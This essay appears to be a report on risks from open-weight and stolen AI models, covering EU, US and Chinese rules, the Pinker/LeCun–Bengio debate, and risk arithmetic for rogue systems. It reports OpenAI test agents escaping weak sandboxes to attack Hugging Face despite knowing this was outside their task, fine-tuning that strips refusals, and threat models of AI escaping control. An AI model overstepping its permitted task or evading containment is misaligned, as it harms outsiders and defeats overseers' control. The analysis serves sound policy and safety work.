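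This is a strong example of what a capable open model can do for a defender. It doesn't show that developers should publish such models without testing them, and Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. A hosting company could solve part of the problem by giving vetted investigators a version of its model with fewer restrictions. That would not help a company that couldn't send the data to an outside host or hadn't arranged access before the attack.

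The disagreement about timing is harder to settle. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. The case of published weights favours Amodei's position, because developers can't recall them. A rule made after the first serious harm could stop the next release but not the model that caused the harm. Waiting for harm is reasonable with a product that its maker can recall.

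His post also leaves a large gap in the proposal because it doesn't specify what test result should block a release. He acknowledges that testing would have to be global, which would require China's agreement. In June 2026, President Trump revived a federal review of models before their release, but the White House later chose not to publish its framework for evaluating leading models, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework covers what an attacker could do with a model's weights.

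### Who is responsible for a changed model

When someone fine-tunes another company's model, a law can hold the original developer, the modifier, or both responsible for the result. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) give the modifier a developer's duties only if the change to the model is significant. The main indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

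For a given model, training compute rises roughly in proportion to the amount of training text. If the original developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of that, when they tried to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models. Removing refusals can take far less, so a modifier could remove every safeguard without coming near the threshold.

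The Commission acknowledges that few modifications would currently meet the one-third threshold. The threshold spares hospitals and small companies from a leading developer's obligations when they adapt a model. It is only an indicator, and according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines call for a case-by-case judgement of what counts as a significant change. The Commission could perhaps argue that removing a powerful model's safeguards changes its risk enough to qualify. But the Commission's FAQ states the one-third rule more firmly, and the guidelines are not legally binding, so a court would make the final decision.

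In practice, EU rules leave most of the responsibility for small modifications with the original developer, who has to anticipate them before release. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) expect rules for original developers to be necessary, because they are few and well resourced, while modifiers are numerous and varied. Because original developers can't foresee every change, the paper suggests that governments also prepare narrow obligations, such as testing the changed model for new dangerous abilities, for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These rules won't deter a criminal who modifies a model in secret, but they could influence a company that publishes altered versions under its own name.

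American proposals have more often tried to guarantee that someone can switch a model off.

| Law or bill | What it requires | Copies outside the developer's control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | The developer must be able to shut a model down fully | Excluded from the shutdown rule | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Large developers must publish and follow a safety and security plan | No shutdown rule | In force |
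| RAISE Act, New York | Similar to SB 53 | No shutdown rule | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US Congress | The developer must be able to slow, suspend or shut down a covered system | Depends on which systems it covers | Introduced in summer 2026 |

SB 1047 defined a full shutdown to include only copies that the developer controlled. Developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, so a stricter rule would in effect have banned the publication of any model the bill covered.

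Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act face the same choice. Another bill from the same summer, the Frontier Act, would let the government suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. A suspension could stop a release or shut down a dangerous model inside a company, but it would have no practical effect on copies other people already had. Both bills will lapse unless they become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

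### China's draft export controls

Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, China's government can influence future releases more directly than the US government or the EU can. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities. The proposal would also ban exports of some software that writes malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure or government systems.

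The ministries' proposal would let a Chinese company offer foreigners a covered model through a website or app without a licence, but the company would need one to install the model's weights on computers abroad. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry's concern that criminals or other non-state groups might acquire dangerous technology. ChinaTalk's analysts think the ministries also want to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property. The two aims may lead to different decisions about a model that is commercially valuable but not especially dangerous.

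The controls could have little effect on open-weight models. They would exempt technology that is already public, including the published weights of Kimi K3. The ministry has also promised automatic licences for open-source development, so companies could export once they had registered. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The size threshold would also exclude most of the small models that an operator could run secretly at home, although a few might be covered because of a top-ten ranking.

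The proposal was still a draft in mid-November, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. A temporary requirement to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately, and the firm's lawyers interpret it as covering licences for foreigners to use model weights. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account linked to state television, reports that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open releases and overseas licensing.

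Ding and Anderson connect the new caution of Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot to these signals from the government. The timing is consistent with that, but Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons for keeping its best weights private, and the companies were facing American criticism too. If the controls do make developers more careful, it may be mainly because they show that the government is paying attention, since the formal process for publishing remains fairly easy.

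### What remains possible after release

In October 2026, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. If the hackers ran downloaded copies, DeepSeek could not stop them, but police could arrest them and the companies whose computers they used could cut off their access. Laws against hacking and fraud apply whether or not the operator changed the model, but are hard to enforce when the operator is in a country that won't cooperate.

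Removing altered models from download websites hinders only casual users. Companies that rent out computers have more influence over a serious operator who wants to run one of the largest models. They can check new customers' identities and investigate sudden requests for more processors, such as the request made by the intruder that Google's analysts described in September. These checks would do little to stop someone from running a small model on a gaming computer.

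Governments can regulate companies that rent out computing power. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Some data centres already providing these services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule targets developers of new models, not people who run modified copies, but it shows that a government can regulate access to processors across borders.

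It could also slow the marginal-risk ratchet. A person familiar with Moonshot told VOA that if the company lost all its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Defenders would have longer to prepare for each new model. How long the slowdown lasts depends partly on whether Chinese chipmakers can supply enough processors for training.

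Making likely targets harder to attack helps whichever model an attacker uses. After the break-in, Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, replaced stolen passwords and keys, and changed its alerts so that a serious warning would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It also advised other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need one. Manufacturers could stop selling television boxes with an open maintenance connection. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether customers are asking for anything that could help make a biological weapon. These measures don't depend on finding the modified model or knowing who altered it, but someone has to pay for them at every hospital, company and factory that an attacker might target.

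## Whether the developer's intent still matters

Some prominent scientists doubt that AI will seek power. They argue that machines have only the drives people give them, and that nobody has a good reason to build one that wants power. This argument is reasonable when applied to the companies that develop leading models. It is less convincing when applied to everyone who can download or steal a model's weights, because the developer doesn't decide what those people do with them.

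### The reassuring argument

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the source of Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and says it doesn't supply the goal. Humans combine intelligence with a drive to dominate rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. Engineers design AI, so they could make a highly intelligent machine with no wish to dominate anyone.

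Pinker also argues that a machine that did want power could do little without human help, because it would need energy, materials and factories. He expects people to test AI before they rely on it, as they do with other technology. He writes that although anyone can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can switch off, the simple answer is not to build one.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, takes much the same view. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that AI never had to evolve a survival instinct, so it can serve whatever goals people set. They expected people to use AI as a weapon, but thought the machines would stay under human command even in the worst case.

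*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the public argument that the article started among AI researchers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered the article with an example of instrumental convergence. He described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee and has a button that disables anyone who might switch it off. The robot would do best to press the button. LeCun replied that a designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and compared it to building a car without brakes. He concluded that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such".

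Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't come with a desire for power. Even the version of GPT-4o without safety training showed no general hostility. But if a model's goals are separate from its intelligence, someone who holds the weights can change the goals and keep the intelligence. LeCun said in the 2019 debate that machines would be much easier to control than people because "we" could alter their objectives directly. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights can do the same.

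A malicious operator would also provide the human help that Pinker thought a power-seeking machine would lack. The operator can rent computers, open bank accounts and restart the system when it crashes.

Pinker has since changed his emphasis. In September 2026, according to ITHome's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he still considered talk of human extinction exaggerated but took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously. He also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. The second admission weakens his earlier argument more, because that argument relied on people testing their machines carefully before giving them any power.

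### Bengio's reply

Yoshua Bengio agrees that most people would never build a dangerous autonomous AI. But in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), he argues that once a method for building one is widely available, one or a few people who want to cause mass death could use it. He lists anger over injustice, racial hatred, conspiracy theories, religious cults and psychotic episodes among the reasons someone might want to. The damage such people do is currently limited because they are few and generally lack the means. A widely available method would remove the second limit.

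In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio also responds to the suggestion that people should just not build dangerous machines. He writes that people may build one anyway because they are greedy or malicious, because they don't realise it is unsafe, or because they knowingly take an excessive risk. His example of such a risk is the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite uncertainty about whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

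Discovering a safe design would not be enough either. Bengio is quite confident that engineers could build an AI that answers questions but has no goals of its own. But someone else could then turn it into an agent, as Auto-GPT did with an OpenAI chatbot model.

#### Where the two sides disagree

Bengio asks people to estimate how likely each of four statements is to be true, to help them find the source of their disagreement. All four assume that society makes no major changes, such as new regulation. He calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks.

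| Statement | Reasons for optimism | Bengio's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A. Within ten years, a midsize company will be able to afford to build a superhuman AI | In 2018 Pinker found the idea of general machine intelligence "barely coherent" | It will probably take 5 to 20 years, counting from 2023 |
| B. Someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic | Pinker's advice is not to build one | A few violent or misguided people are enough |
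| C. Someone's instructions will make such an AI autonomous and dangerously misaligned | LeCun thinks only an incompetent designer would leave out the safeguards | Nobody yet knows how to specify safe goals reliably |
| D. Existing defences will prevent a catastrophe even if B or C happens | LeCun expects specialised defensive AI to win, given similar computing power | Defensive AI would help, but it must itself be safe, and it may not be enough |

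Later progress has weakened Pinker's objection to statement A. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander points out that Pinker doubted further progress at several stages since GPT-2, and that later models overcame the failures he cited. LeCun's position on A is closer to Bengio's than his tone suggests. He doesn't think language models can lead to human-level AI, but in 2025 he thought other designs might reach it in five to ten years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*.

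Bengio combines the four estimates into one figure for the risk of catastrophe:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that someone puts A at 50%, B at 90%, C at 50% and D at 90%. The risk is then 4.75%. If LeCun persuades this person that designers will never leave out safeguards by accident, C falls to zero, but the risk falls only to 4.5%. If the person instead becomes less confident in society's defences and lowers D to 50%, the risk rises to almost 24%.

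The argument that nobody would carelessly build a power-seeking machine mainly addresses C, so it does little to reassure anyone who thinks somebody will build one deliberately. For them, the outcome depends mostly on whether defenders with stronger models can stop the system.

This also explains how LeCun can believe that existential threats need deliberate design and still want developers to give everyone the weights. According to Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025), he argues that a variety of open systems is safer because people could choose among them and a few companies would not control everything they see. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models.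 LeCun's position is consistent if defence beats attack, but if it doesn't, open release gives anyone who wants to design a threat much of what they need.

Bengio accepts that many safe AI systems of similar strength could help hold off a rogue one. He worries most about a sudden advance that puts one system so far ahead that nothing comparable could oppose it. He would therefore keep the weights of large general-purpose systems private if people could turn those systems into weapons, ideally under neutral international organisations. Such an advance would probably happen inside a leading developer, so it matters for modified models mainly if someone steals the weights.

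### The reply in four premises

Applied to models whose weights have left the developer, Bengio's reply needs four premises.

1. Many parties hold the weights of capable models.
2. Some of them want a system that seeks power.
3. Some of those who want one can build it and keep it running.
4. It would do serious harm before anyone stopped it.

There is strong evidence for premise 1 in the case of open-weight models, since people have downloaded some of them millions of times. As far as anyone knows, it is false for the strongest closed models, since nobody has publicly confirmed a theft.

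Premise 2 can mean that some people want a system that gains power for them, or that some want a system beyond all human control. Many people want the first kind, including the criminals in the Symantec case. There is much less evidence that anyone wants the second. ChaosGPT is the best-known case, and Bengio described it as a joke. But few people attempt something that obviously can't work, so the small number of attempts with weak models is poor evidence of how many there would be with a strong one. The premise also requires only a handful of people worldwide who want this.

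Whether premise 3 is true depends on who keeps the system running. An operator can already keep it running by paying for the computers. Nobody has shown that a modified model could keep itself running alone outside a laboratory.

Premise 4 is true of AI agents that people direct. Spies and criminals have already done serious damage with them, mostly using unmodified models. For a system that runs without an operator, there are no cases to learn from, and the harm would depend on how quickly defenders found it.

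The evidence therefore supports the reply well as a warning about people who use modified models to gain power for themselves. The reply's warning about independent machines depends on premise 3, for which the evidence is incomplete but getting stronger as models improve.

### How rare cases add up

Bengio's point about "one or a few" people has a simple mathematical form. Let N be the number of parties who hold the weights, and let p be the chance that any one of them builds a power-seeking system and gets it running. The chance that a particular holder doesn't is 1 − p. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so

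chance that at least one does = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 1,000 holders each have an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If only 50 of them have the necessary skill, and each of those still has a 0.1% chance, the figure drops to about 5%. Other changes to the assumptions can matter just as much.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one such system |
|---|---|
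| 1,000 holders, 0.1% each | 63% |
| 50 skilled holders, 0.1% each | 5% |
| 1,000 holders, with each chance halved by deterrence | 39% |
| 1,000 holders, with each chance cut to a tenth by deterrence | 10% |
| Two holders at 50% each, 998 at zero | 75% |
| A 10% chance that current models are good enough; if they are, 1,000 holders at 1% each | 10% |

The average holder has the same 0.1% chance in the first row and the last two, yet the results range from 10% to 75%, so an average is not enough to estimate the risk.

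The example of two holders at 50% shows why it is wrong to give every holder the same p. A hospital that adapts a model to its medical notes has practically no chance of building a power-seeking system, while a committed extremist with good engineers might have a substantial chance. If holders act independently and their individual chances add up to the same total, at least one success is more likely when that total is concentrated in fewer holders.

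In the last row, the holders' chances depend on something they share, such as whether current models can sustain themselves. This makes it much less likely that any system appears. But if the models are good enough, the expected number of systems is ten, which makes the danger worse. Holders also influence one another. One could publish working methods that others copy, or a first attack could lead governments to restrict access before a second.

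Deterrence lowers p more for some holders than for others. The threat of prison may stop a criminal who wants to spend the profits, and the threat of exposure may restrain a government. Neither is likely to stop someone who expects to die in the attack or believes that AI ought to replace humanity. In the example where two of the 1,000 holders are dangerous, deterring the other 998 would not reduce the risk.

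As the skill required falls, more people could succeed. If the number of skilled holders doubled every year from 50, there would be 800 after four years, and the chance would rise from 5% to 55%. Skilled people can speed up this growth by publishing models they have already altered. AI agents are also taking over some of the difficult technical work, such as installing a model on another machine. Bengio notes that people can give an AI goals in ordinary language, so almost anyone could give it a harmful one.

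The formula also leaves out time. If each skilled holder has a 0.1% chance per year of producing such a system, and that chance stays the same, 50 holders would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one in a single year and a 39% chance over ten years.

None of this gives a forecast, because nobody knows p. With 5 million holders, a one-in-a-million chance for each would make at least one such system almost certain, while a one-in-a-billion chance would give about 0.5%. No available evidence shows which value is closer to the truth. The formula does show that the good intentions of almost everyone provide little protection when the number of holders is very large. It also shows that restricting access helps. When the overall chance is small, cutting the number of holders by a factor of 1,000 cuts the chance by about the same factor, which is why Bengio includes such a restriction in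 his discussion of the risk.

### What developers' intentions still decide

A developer can't control what a thief wants, but its earlier decisions affect nearly every number in these calculations. It can hold N near zero by keeping the model hosted, for as long as its security works, whereas publishing the weights can raise N to thousands or millions in a day. It also influences what a modified copy will be able to do, for example by filtering the training data.

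The developer's intentions also affect the goals and habits a model has before anyone modifies it. OpenAI's training rewarded its research model for getting around obstacles, and anyone who obtained the weights would get that habit too. If a developer instead rewards agents for stopping at the limits of their permission, an attacker has more work to do but can still do it.

Most users aren't attackers, and a company that uses a model to answer its customers has every reason to keep the model's safeguards. These users get more or less the behaviour that the developer trained in, so the developer's training matters a great deal for accidents. An ordinary business that gives an agent a difficult task and too much access could end up with a power-seeking system it never wanted, and good training makes that less likely.

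In Bengio's terms, a developer's intentions strongly influence C, the accidental route, but have less influence on B, the deliberate route. LeCun hopes to go further and build systems that can pursue their set objectives only within built-in guardrails, which Digital Watch describes as making them safe by construction. If this works, it could prevent many accidents. It would protect against deliberate modification only if the guardrails were also hard to remove, and experience with trained refusals is discouraging on that point.

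### Intention, foresight and negligence

The claim that no company wants a power-seeking AI is about intention. A company can be responsible for an outcome in other ways.

A developer intends an outcome if it aims at that outcome, whether as an end or as a means. It foresees an outcome if it expects it to result from its actions, even if it would prefer otherwise. It is negligent if it fails to take the care a reasonable developer would, whether or not it thought about the outcome. The same harm can be unintended, foreseen and the result of negligence.

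A company that publishes a capable model today almost certainly foresees that someone will remove the model's refusals. That doesn't mean the company intends this or that publishing is wrong. Drug companies foresee that some patients will suffer side effects, but they sell the medicine because they expect it to do more good than harm. Still, a company that foresees harm needs a better defense than not having wanted it. It has to show that the benefits justify the risk and that it took reasonable steps to reduce that risk. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is evidence that it foresaw misuse and took some care to limit it.

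Theft is harder to judge. Anthropic has admitted that its security doesn't cover the most sophisticated state attacks, so if a state stole one of its models, the company would have foreseen the possibility. Whether it had been negligent would depend on the standard of care. By industry standards, it might have done nothing unusual. But if a model is dangerous enough, matching the industry's security may not be reasonable care, and a careful developer might delay building the model until it had the security to protect it.

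People disagreed in the same way about the break-in at Hugging Face. LeCun told Fortune that OpenAI's agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable". *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible. *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (The Korea Times, 2026) similarly blames recent incidents on poor oversight and engineering, which companies could reduce with known security practices, and asks the US Congress to clarify who is liable when such incidents harm outsiders.

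Critics have good reason to blame OpenAI, because its containment and monitoring both failed. But LeCun goes too far in saying that the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked, since the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The weak sandbox let them get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried.

Both faults can exist at once, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. Better sandboxes would protect outsiders from a developer's own tests, but not from a copy that a thief runs without a sandbox, which would keep whatever habits the developer had trained into it.

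In the 2019 debate, LeCun's answer to Russell assumed that negligence on this scale would require extraordinary stupidity. Russell's counterexample was Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun had mentioned that the company no longer maximised the number of links people clicked on, and Russell replied that it must therefore have given a powerful system the wrong objective, even though it employed clever people. Facebook could change the objective because it controlled the system, but a developer that makes the same kind of mistake in a published model can correct only its own copy.

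### Misuse or loss of control

The Decoder divides AI risks into what people do with AI and what a superior AI might do to people. A system that a third party builds to seek power doesn't fit neatly into either class, and it may move from one to the other.

As long as the operator can stop or redirect the system, its attacks are misuse, even if a person approves few or none of its steps. Once nobody can stop or redirect it, humans have lost control, though the operator is still to blame for starting it. Zador and LeCun wrote that in the worst case the robots would remain under our command and people would have only themselves to blame. But people may also be entirely responsible for creating a system that none of them can stop.

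The hardest case to classify is a system that someone deliberately builds to escape everyone's control. Building it is misuse, because a person chose a harmful purpose. If it works, the result is also a loss of control, because nobody is in charge of the system. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, endorses the mathematician Norbert Wiener's view that a machine's danger to society comes from "what man makes of it". This is a fair account of where such a system would come from, but it doesn't help the people who have to shut it down.

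Misuse by an operator and a system that can run without one need different remedies. Against misuse, governments can threaten, arrest or negotiate with the operator, and a cloud company can close the operator's account. These measures work because the system stops when the operator wants it to or can no longer pay. Once a system can run without its operator, an arrest may help investigators learn how it works, but the copies will keep running. Defenders then have to find the computers running the copies, remove the model and close the weaknesses it used to get in before it copies itself elsewhere.

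Preventing malicious use also takes different measures from preventing accidents. Much AI safety research aims to make models do what their operators intend. This reduces the risk that an honest operator will lose control of an agent, but it could also give a malicious operator a more dependable tool, one less likely to wander off task or lie about its results. Restricting who can get capable weights keeps dangerous models away from malicious operators, but it doesn't stop an accident at the company that built them.

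Defenders may have to act before they know whether a person is directing an attack or a model is acting on its own, as Hugging Face did until OpenAI traced the break-in to its own test. A modified model could leave defenders uncertain for much longer, because its operator would have no reason to come forward and might not know what the model had done. Investigators would need to look for a person to arrest and for machines to disconnect at the same time.
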